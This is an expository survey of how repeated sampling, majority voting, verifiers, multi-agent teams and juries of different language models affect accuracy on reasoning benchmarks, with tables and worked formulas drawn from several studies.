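Althoubi compared answers with and without a long chain of thought on GPQA Diamond and four other tests, using two Qwen3 models that anyone can download. The models have 8 and 32 billion parameters, and each can answer in either mode. Switching the reasoning mode leaves the weights unchanged, so differences in training can't explain the results. Althoubi drew eight samples per question in each mode and calculated the collision rate for questions with at least two wrong samples.

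| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The collision rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. But the comparisons involve only two models, so they aren't fully independent. Several of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, so the main evidence is that all ten are in the same direction.

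Part of the increase could have come from comparing different questions. With reasoning on, the models made far fewer mistakes, and the questions they still got wrong may have had especially tempting wrong answers. So Althoubi repeated the comparisons using only questions on which the model had at least two wrong samples in both modes. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, but in the other nine the collision rate was again higher with reasoning on, typically by about 0.12.

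Althoubi also found fewer distinct answers with reasoning on. On MATH-500, for example, the smaller model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer distinct answers even if its mistakes are just as varied.

Reasoning also left far fewer questions on which voting was likely to fail, although more concentrated errors should make voting less effective. Althoubi counted the questions on which at most three of the eight samples were right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, their share fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on. The share fell much more on AIME than on GPQA Diamond. For the smaller model, it fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME and from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA Diamond.

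Voting removed a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, both for models using a reasoning mode and for models not using one. Althoubi compared four of each, counting each Qwen3 model once in each group. Going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning group and 3.5 for the other. The reasoning models were already about 95% accurate, so they had less room to improve.

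A direct test of whether concentrated errors make voting less accurate was inconclusive. Among questions with one to three right samples, the vote was correct on 9.8% for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but the reasoning models had too few such questions to rule out chance.

This is compatible with *The Hot Mess of AI*, which found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer. That study compared longer and shorter reasoning and measured variation across all answers, whereas Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers. A model's mistakes can be more alike with reasoning than without it, and still become more varied as the reasoning gets longer. Suppose a model's mistakes on a question are split equally among ten wrong answers when reasoning is off. When reasoning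 is on, its mistakes are all the same wrong answer in shorter runs and are split equally between two in longer runs. The collision rate is then 0.1 without reasoning, 1 for short reasoning and 0.5 for long reasoning.

### Giving confident samples more weight

If confident samples are more often right, giving them more weight in the vote should improve the result. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* illustrates this with a two-option question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time. If every right sample received double weight, the right answer would win with just over a third of the samples, and the accuracy of a five-sample vote would rise from 68% to 91%. A real confidence score is much less reliable because it has to be calculated without knowing which samples are right.

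Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight model set-ups and five tests, a total of 280 combinations. The weights were based on scores such as the probability of the answer, the length of the response and the number of hedging words like "maybe". One method combined six scores. None of the combinations was significantly better than an ordinary vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

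Weighting changed the result in only 1.5% of cases, and in those cases the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The meaning of a score could also change with the model's settings. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning off, a high probability for the final answer was a sign that the answer was right, but with reasoning on it was a sign that the answer was wrong. The larger model did not show this reversal.

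Bahuguna's study suggests that confidence helps so little partly because the model's reasoning has probably already determined the answer by the time it writes the option letter. Bahuguna examined a further 12,672 samples from Qwen2.5-7B. Even in those that disagreed with the most common answer, the letter the model wrote was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next most likely letter.

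Across the whole test, 82% of right samples had a very large gap between the two letters, compared with 76% of wrong ones. Bahuguna found no detectable difference between right and wrong samples for the same question. A confidence score can therefore be higher on easier questions without helping a weighted vote choose between competing answers to the same question.

Other scores may do better. Bahuguna notes that every score tested in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* could to some extent distinguish right from wrong samples within a question. Althoubi's negative result applies only to votes over eight samples, and Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting.

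## Finding a correct answer and recognising it

A vote discards a right answer that turns up in only a few samples, whereas checking needs just one right sample. Coverage, also called pass@k, measures how often that sample exists. It is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. If a question has a success rate of p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage on one question = 1 − (1 − p)^k

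If each independent sample has a 1% chance of being correct, a hundred samples include at least one correct answer about 63% of the time. It takes about 300 samples to reach 95% and 459 to reach 99%.

A researcher who has drawn N samples and found c correct ones can estimate coverage for any smaller k without drawing more. Brown and colleagues calculated the chance that k samples picked at random from the N include at least one correct one. That chance is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

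### Why coverage rises slowly over a whole test

In tests by Brown and colleagues, Pythia-160M, a very small model, answered 0.27% of a set of competition problems correctly with one attempt each, and its coverage reached 57% with 10,000 attempts per problem. If every problem had the same 0.27% success rate, 10,000 attempts would produce 27 right answers per problem on average, and coverage would be almost 100%. Gemma-2B had a single-attempt rate of 0.02% on programming problems and reached 7.1% coverage, while equal success rates would have given about 86%. Coverage falls short because the model solves a few problems fairly often and almost never solves many others.

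Brown and colleagues found that, across several models and tests, coverage often rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in samples. Curves based on a power law fitted most, but not all, of the results. This was puzzling because, under the formula for a single question, the failure rate falls exponentially, which is much faster.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slow rise to differences in difficulty between problems. In Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on 128 competition problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but the average over problems followed a power law.

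A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the success rates on a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k samples is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

Ten per cent of the questions remain unsolved after 9 samples, and 1% after 99. A question with a success rate of 0.5 per sample would have a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after 9.

More generally, k samples solve most questions whose success rate is well above 1/k and few whose success rate is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of questions with a success rate under 1/k. If that share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), so does the average failure rate. Halving the failure rate then takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, or twice as many if b is 1 and sixteen times as many if b is 0.25. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law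 in the average failure rate requires this kind of build-up of questions with success rates near zero.

The power law breaks down if every question has a success rate of at least, say, 1%, because the average failure rate then eventually falls exponentially too. It also breaks down if the model has no chance of solving some questions, because coverage then levels off below 100%. None of the Pythia models solved any problem in the programming test, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

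### Coverage without a way to check

Higher coverage is useful only if someone can tell which sample is right. Brown and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on the competition problems from 82.9% to 98.4% by increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000. They also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: a plurality vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5% to 41.4%.

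Bay and Yearick measured the same gap in public logs of repeated sampling.

| Test | Model | Samples per problem | Coverage | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 88% | 45% |

On 43% of the MATH-500 problems, the small model produced the right answer in at least one sample, but that answer did not win the vote. The vote's accuracy had already levelled off, so more samples would mainly increase this percentage.

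Coverage can overstate a model's ability because it also counts lucky guesses. Random guessing on a four-option question has a 99% chance of hitting the right option at least once in 16 tries. Luck seems to matter less when the answer is a number. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning in 105 samples that had reached the listed answer on GSM8K, and found it valid in 96. Three of the other nine came from a problem whose listed answer was wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so this was the only problem it was marked as failing.

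Nitarach's competition entry gives figures for a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, on 50 olympiad-level problems. A vote over eight attempts solved 39.3 problems on average across 21 runs, and 42 in the best run. The competition's hosts estimated the same model's coverage at about 45.5 problems with 20 attempts each and about 49 with 100. The average is 6.2 problems below 45.5, and the best run is 3.5 below. Nitarach gives the best run's gap as six points, which fits the average instead. The average is the fairer comparison because the best of 21 runs partly reflects luck.

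Nitarach attributes the whole gap to right answers that lost the vote. Some of it must have another cause, because the votes were taken over only eight attempts, while the hosts' figure allows for 20. A perfect selector choosing among eight attempts would have gained less than 6.2 problems. The hosts' estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 43 to 48.

### Proof checkers, tests and scorers

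A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a perfect verifier. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so one valid proof among 10,000 attempts is enough. However, someone first has to state the problem in the checker's language, and if they make a mistake, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Test suites try a program on a limited set of inputs, so a faulty program can pass. They can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could both pass and fail the same solution. Some solutions left a list in no fixed order and passed only when the order happened to match the expected one. In their other programming benchmark, some problems allowed several correct outputs but the tests accepted just one. Of 122 problems that came with solutions known to be correct, 35 had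 at least one of those solutions fail the tests.

Most questions have no proof checker or test suite, so people usually rely on another model to judge the answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The table gives average accuracy over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

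| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First sample only | 68.4% |
| The model checks its own samples | 68.2% |
| Average score of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Plurality vote | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 91.9% |

The paper reports an average of 66.9% for self-checking, but the four test scores it lists average 68.2%. By either figure, having the model check 100 of its own samples was no better than taking the first sample. The top-ranked reward model was barely better than a vote, which needs no second model.

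### How false acceptances limit the gain

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers sets a ceiling of its own. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. A program draws samples until the verifier accepts one, and gives up after k. Each sample has a probability A of being accepted, where

A = p + (1 − p)f

The first accepted answer is right with probability p/A, no matter how long it took to find. The program therefore returns a right answer with probability

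(p/A) × [1 − (1 − A)^k]

As k grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches p/A. The table gives the result for a question with a success rate of 1%.

| Samples allowed | No false acceptances | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 44% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 91% | 50% | 9.2% |

If the verifier wrongly accepts one answer in ten, samples beyond the first few dozen don't help here. Even a verifier that wrongly accepts only one in a hundred limits the chance of success to about half.

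The ceiling is lowest on the hardest questions. When f is 1%, the ceiling is 99% for a question the model answers correctly half the time, but only 9% for one it answers correctly one time in a thousand. Taking many samples raises coverage mainly by producing correct answers to such hard questions, so a verifier that works well on ordinary questions may add little where extra samples are supposed to help.

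A vote among the accepted answers can exceed this ceiling. With p and f both at 1%, a thousand samples produce about ten accepted right answers and ten accepted wrong ones. The right answer wins easily if the ten wrong answers all differ, but the vote is close to a coin toss if the verifier keeps accepting the same wrong answer.

### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues came much closer to perfect selection with Weaver, a method that combines the outputs of 33 reward models and judges, which are ordinary language models instructed to grade answers. These verifiers differed greatly in quality, so a plain average gave the poor ones too much influence. Choosing good weights normally requires many answers already marked right or wrong, which a user seldom has.

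Weaver estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Let s be the share of all sampled answers that are right. Verifier i accepts right answers at a rate of a_i and wrong ones at a rate of b_i. If the errors of verifiers i and j are independent, then

P(both accept) = s × a_i × a_j + (1 − s) × b_i × b_j

Anyone can count how often two verifiers both accept an answer, without knowing which answers are right. Each pair of verifiers gives another equation, and with enough pairs a program can solve for all the acceptance rates. The share s comes from typically five to ten questions with known answers. Weaver then picks the sample most likely to be right, given all the verdicts on it.

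On the four tests in the table, it reached 87.7%, closing about four-fifths of the gap between the vote and perfect selection. But the 33 verifiers are other models with their own training, and some are as large as the model that wrote the answers. Much of the gain must come from the knowledge in those models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, but they sorted the questions by the share of samples that were right, which a user without the answers couldn't do.

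The verifiers are only roughly independent because they share some biases on hard questions, so each additional one helped less. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of olympiad problems with very few correct samples, as the calculation of false acceptances would predict. It requires a lot of computation, since every verifier has to score every sample. The researchers avoided most of that computation by training one small model to imitate Weaver's scores, and this model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on the GPQA Diamond science questions.

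### Reading the samples together

A verifier usually grades one sample at a time. A model can instead compare many samples and choose one, or write a new answer that draws on several. The winning entry in the previous year's olympiad competition used GenSelect, which compares samples and chooses one, along with custom training. Nitarach lists the entry's score as 34 out of 50, but that score doesn't show how much GenSelect and the training each contributed.

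*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a design that merges runs to solve puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Several copies of the model study the examples separately, and each writes a summary with a proposed rule, a rough procedure and a statement of its confidence. A second stage then works from all the summaries. In principle it can find a rule that none of the copies had complete, which is impossible for a method that only selects one copy's answer, but it can also combine good summaries into a bad rule.

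A model that reads the candidate answers doesn't always choose better than a majority vote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave gpt-oss-120b the five most common answers from a much smaller model and asked it to choose one. This raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on one set of competition problems and lowered it by 1.1 points on another. When the small model judged its own five most common answers, and could change the majority answer only if its verdicts were unanimous, the gain was 0.1 points.

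### When to override a vote

Ma and Zhang's main experiment shows the most that any selector could gain over voting. They put 150 recent competition problems to three open-weight reasoning models and took a vote over 16 samples. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in 87.7%. The samples therefore contained the right answer in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. Correcting the other wrong votes requires an answer that is not among the 16 samples.

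The new answers came from three sources: more reasoning by the same model, Python programs written by the same model and then executed, and reasoning by one of the other two models. Each source supplied eight more attempts. If enough of the eight agreed on an answer different from the one that had won the vote, their answer replaced the winner. The replacement could turn a wrong answer into a right one (a rescue) or a right answer into a wrong one (a regression). The table gives rescues minus regressions per 100 cases.

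| Source of the eight attempts | 5 of 8 must agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Drawing eight more independent samples from the same model hardly changed the results, as expected, because they come from the same distribution as the first 16. In 31% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new samples gave the same wrong answer. In most of the other cases, the new samples were too divided for any answer to reach the threshold of five.

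Programs did better, with 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases when five had to agree. Requiring six removed all the regressions and reduced rescues by only 0.2 per 100 cases. Writing a program leads the model to use a different method, such as trying every case, and the computer carries it out without arithmetic slips. In a side experiment, Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-20b predict what its programs would print instead of running them. Running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions changed no votes. That gain came from only five problems, so it is weak evidence that execution is what matters.

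A more accurate model produced the most rescues, 9.0 per 100 cases at the lowest threshold. The weakest of the three models scored 69.6% alone and 83.6% when the strongest could override it. But a vote over only the strongest model's eight attempts was simpler and scored 84.0%, without the weakest model's 16 attempts.

### Runs that share their progress

Independent runs can't use one another's discoveries. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) compared them with teams of identical copies that worked at the same time and shared a folder. The copies had no assigned roles, so each claimed a different approach and posted its results and failures to a common log. Each was told to adopt another copy's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

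The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules, the goal and the controls. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a game counted as solved if any copy finished every level.

| Copies | Solved by independent copies | Solved by a team | Independent copies needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
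| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

A team of three copies did as well as about four times as many independent copies, and a team of five did as well as 6.6 times as many. Copies in a team wrote more, so the advantage was smaller when measured in tokens, at 3.8 times for the team of three and 4.9 times for the team of five.

These gains come from very few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at least once. On one of those four, a single copy failed in all 64 trials, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. A single copy given five times the usual number of moves also did far worse than the teams there.

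A better model or better surrounding software can matter much more. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the same 25 games by itself and 85.1% inside a purpose-built system with memory and executable models of each game. (These are the benchmark's official scores, which also reward economical play, so they aren't directly comparable with the solve rates above.)

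Park and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call verified progress sharing. Suppose a task has five stages, and a copy has a 20% chance of completing each one within its budget. A lone copy finishes the task with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%, and the chance that at least one of five independent copies finishes is only 0.16%. If every copy can continue from the first success at each stage, the team needs only one success per stage. The coverage formula puts the chance of that at 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, for each stage, so the chance of completing all five is 14%. The calculation assumes that the copies can tell when a stage is complete and that they keep searching independently afterwards, since five copies that all try the same idea are no better than one.

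In longer projects, copies built on each other's ideas in the same way. In one, they wrote a program to pack shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle, and a scorer rated each version. One copy proposed placing each piece where it touched the most others, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second copy rebuilt the idea from the message in the log and made it fast enough to search properly, and a third extended it to count contact with the walls. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, against 0.883 for the best of 60 single copies. In another project, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol copies compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent copies got to 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461.

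Independent runs did better than teams when budgets were small. In the games, they led until each copy had written about 400,000 tokens, because teams spent effort on coordination before it improved their results. When Park and colleagues divided one copy's allowance of moves among a team of five, the team did worse than a single copy with the whole allowance.

Independent copies also did slightly better than teams on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks on which the copies could not reliably measure partial progress. At least one of two independent copies solved 62.4% of the tasks, while teams of two solved 60.7%. The difference is about one and a half tasks, from only a few trials. The comparison also favours the independent pair, because the official grader picks the better of their two results. Picking one at random would give 52.5%, the success rate of a single copy, whereas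 a team delivers a single result, so no picking is needed.

### How far more copies can go

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that adding copies mainly speeds up work and does much less to make harder problems solvable. Naam was responding to forecasts in which millions of AI researchers working in parallel rapidly improve AI. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds the same benefit, so going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 gains no more than going from one to ten. Coverage curves for independent samples often have this logarithmic shape over a wide range.

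Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit the argument. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the largest improvement came when the number of agents rose from one to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but ten or thirty caught up when they had more time. The newsletter also cites an estimate by Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, that the speed of a GPT-5.6 Sol team grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A team with ten times as many agents would then work only three to five times as fast.

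Park and colleagues' results conflict with part of Naam's case. A team solved a game that no single copy solved, which suggests that teams can do more than save time, at least when the copies can check each step. But the teams had at most five members, within the range where Anthropic also saw the largest gains, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that returns may diminish in larger teams.

The type of task may matter more than the number of copies. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* suggests that large gains may be limited to tasks that divide into parts needing little shared context, but that most economically relevant work will probably qualify. The packing and compression projects did not divide this way, but the copies still gained by building on one another's measured improvements.

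The largest publicised example doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, credited the underlying model and attributed less than 10% of the success to using many agents. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not run the comparison because of the cost.

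## Copies of one model compared with different models

A vote among different models can correct a mistake that every copy of one model repeats, if the other models don't make it too. But the other models are often worse, which lowers the average quality of the votes.

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives the same answer to the same question. A vote among its copies is then also right 80% of the time. If two weaker models join it in a three-way vote and all three make errors independently, the majority is right when the strong model is right and the others aren't both wrong, or when the strong model is wrong and the others are both right. The first line below gives the vote's accuracy if the weaker models are each 70% accurate, and the second gives it if they are each 60% accurate.

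0.8 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.826

0.8 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.744

Suppose a model with 80% accuracy takes a majority vote with two other models, and all three make errors independently. Adding two models with 70% accuracy each raises accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, while adding two with 60% accuracy each lowers it by 5.6. The two added models must each be right more than two thirds of the time for the vote to beat the strong model alone. The gain also depends on independent errors. If the other two models failed on every question the strong one gets wrong, the vote could never be right more than 80% of the time.

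### Six responses from the best model

In a method called Mixture-of-Agents, several models each write a response, and another model, the aggregator, reads them all and writes the final one. The method also suits essays and other free text. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the initial responses need to come from different models. Their alternative, Self-MoA, draws all of them from the single best model.

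The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares responses to everyday instructions with GPT-4's own. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for the judge's preference for long responses. Six models scored between 25.4% and 53.1% on their own. Merging one response from each gave 59.1%, and merging six responses from the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B, gave 65.7% with the same aggregator. The mixed responses were much weaker on average, since the six models averaged only 37.3% alone, but merging them still beat the best model's single response. For two of the leaderboard's strongest models, Self-MoA scored only 2 to 3 points higher than a single response.

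Li and colleagues then used three small models with different strengths on MMLU, on CRUX (which asks for the inputs or outputs of short programs) and on MATH. They tried 13 mixtures of six responses each. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response from the best model for the test | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures on that test | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
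| Six responses from the best model, same aggregator as the mixtures | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Six responses from the best model, which also aggregates | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

Copies did better than every mixture, but on MMLU the margin was only 0.1 points, and on MATH six responses were hardly better than one. The comparison also assumes that the user knows which model is best for each test. When a single model was used for all three tests, copies of the best one averaged 59.7%, slightly less than two of the mixtures, which averaged 59.9% and 60.0%.

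To separate the effects of quality and variety, Li and colleagues compared about 70 combinations of models and temperatures on each test. When quality, measured as the average accuracy of the responses, was one standard deviation higher, the final score was 2.6 to 4.7 points higher. At a given level of quality, the same increase in variety, measured as an effective number of different responses, went with a smaller gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points.

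Combining responses from two models of similar strength did not consistently beat using one model. Alone, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66% on MMLU. Combining six Llama responses gave 71.3%, six Qwen responses 69.0%, and three from each 70.7%. In another test, the aggregator first worked through 30 Qwen responses in small groups. Adding Llama's responses afterward raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding responses from a model about 5% weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5%.

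### Choosing an answer instead of merging them

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that mixing models can pay off if a good judge picks one answer instead of merging them all. Let M be the average quality of a mixed team's answers and O the average quality of its best answer. A selector that gets a fraction s of the way from M to O delivers a quality of M + s(O − M). If copies of the best model deliver a quality of μ, the mixed team is better when

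s > (μ − M) / (O − M)

With μ = 70, M = 60 and O = 80, the selector has to get at least halfway from M to O. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that merging answers is no better than picking one at random, which makes s about zero. They also assume that copies are too alike for a selector to gain anything.

One experiment compared two teams of three models on 42 tasks, ranging from debugging to ethics and fiction. One team had three copies of Claude Opus, and the other had Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each team's final answer was compared with a single Opus answer, so a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement.

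| Team and method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, separate judges |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, judges choose | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus copies, judges choose | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Different models, members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Different models, one model merges | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original judges inflated the top figure because they graded answers they had chosen. They also disagreed widely about the mixed team, which had a win rate of 0.958 when Claude Sonnet judged and 0.595 when DeepSeek did. Two separate judges still preferred the mixed team's chosen answers, but by a much smaller margin. In an unplanned comparison, replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku raised the win rate to 0.929 with the original judges and 0.726 with the separate ones. A selector can discard a weak member's poor answers, so low average quality does less harm than in a vote.

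This theory explains Li and colleagues' results less well than Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest. If merging were no better than a random pick, the mixture on AlpacaEval would have scored close to its members' average of 37.3%, not 59.1%. Merging copies also improved scores, since six merged WizardLM responses scored 12.6 points more than one. Maryanskyy and colleagues did not test merged copies, so we can't tell from their experiment whether copies would have won if merged. The choice of tasks and aggregator may explain much of the difference.

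### A jury of four models

Questions with a single right answer allow a cleaner test of mixing models. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) drew 12 candidate answers per question from Qwen3-235B and compared choosing among them by self-consistency with choosing by a "jury" of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each juror solved the question once without seeing the candidates, and the jurors' most common answer determined which candidate was chosen.

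| Test | Questions | Self-consistency | Jury | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The largest gain, on AIME 2024, amounts to six problems. The OlympiadBench result is stronger evidence because that test is much larger. The gain on GPQA Diamond could be chance.

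Even when both methods use the same candidates, the jury has an advantage because it adds the knowledge of three more models. When the jury answered AIME 2024 directly instead of choosing among Qwen's candidates, it scored 70.0%, which is more than a perfect choice among those candidates could reach. Some jurors were therefore solving problems that Qwen did not solve in 12 attempts. To test whether stronger jurors explained the whole gain, Liu compared groups of the same size and average accuracy. Different models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, which is four or five problems. Liu acknowledges that the vote doesn't beat the best juror when the jurors differ greatly in strength.

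The low scores are another reason for caution. The jury scored only 36.9% when it answered GPQA Diamond directly, while Bahuguna got 34.2% from single samples of Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller and older model. Something in the set-up, such as a limit on answer length, probably lowered the jurors' scores. If so, part of the jury's advantage may depend on which models that restriction affected least.

Liu also measured error correlations directly. They averaged 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between different models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Different training made the errors less alike, but much of the correlation remained.

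No vote can detect an error that all the jurors make together. For M jurors who share the same success rate p on a question, Liu calculates how often this happens as

P(all give the same wrong answer) = mean of (1 − p)^M × s^M

where s is the probability that a wrong juror gives one particular tempting answer. In the earlier test with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, four such jurors would all be wrong on 12% of questions, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent across the test. If s is one half, they would all give the tempting answer on 0.75% of questions.

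In Liu's tests, all four jurors gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of GPQA Diamond questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, but never on AIME problems. Liu found that in the GPQA Diamond cases, the jurors had often applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit. The MMLU-Pro figure more likely reflects shared misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key than the ten-option format, which Liu says forces wrong answers to coincide. Four jurors who picked wrong options at random would all match on only about one question in 700.

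### How alike different models' errors are

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a program is correct or whether evidence supports a claim. They describe each vote with a hidden score that has a part common to all voters and a part specific to one:

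score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

W is the common part of a voter's hidden score, ε is the voter's own part, and both follow a standard normal distribution. A voter is right if its hidden score falls below a cutoff c, which depends on its accuracy p. The correlation between two voters' hidden scores, ρ, is usually higher than the correlation in whether their answers are right, so it isn't directly comparable with Liu's figures.

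In a very large group, half the voters have an ε below zero and half have one above it. The majority is therefore right when √ρ × W is below c. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

The estimated correlation ρ averaged 0.84 for repeated samples of one model and about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. If each voter is 80% accurate, the formula gives a majority vote among an unlimited number of voters an error rate of 17.9% at the higher correlation and 13.9% at the lower one. A single voter's error rate is 20%, so voting would remove about a tenth of the errors with copies of one model and about three tenths with different models. These figures are only a guide, because the formula assumes equally accurate voters. In the data, taking a majority of three samples from one model hardly reduced its errors.

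Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors. After accounting for capability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear link between models being from the same family and making similar errors on items that a voter should reject. Measuring how often models fail on the same items is a better way to assemble a group than relying on who developed them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of a vote among many different models. The study gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the chance level for the 87% figure is higher because it is based on the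 most popular wrong option.

A vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The models averaged about 74.6%, so the vote was nearly ten points better than a model picked at random. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5% alone, but that is true only for someone who already knows from testing which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though that figure must include some lucky guesses.

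Manrique and colleagues also found that the strongest models chose the same options as each other most often, whichever company made them. This is weaker evidence of shared errors, because models that are usually right must usually agree.

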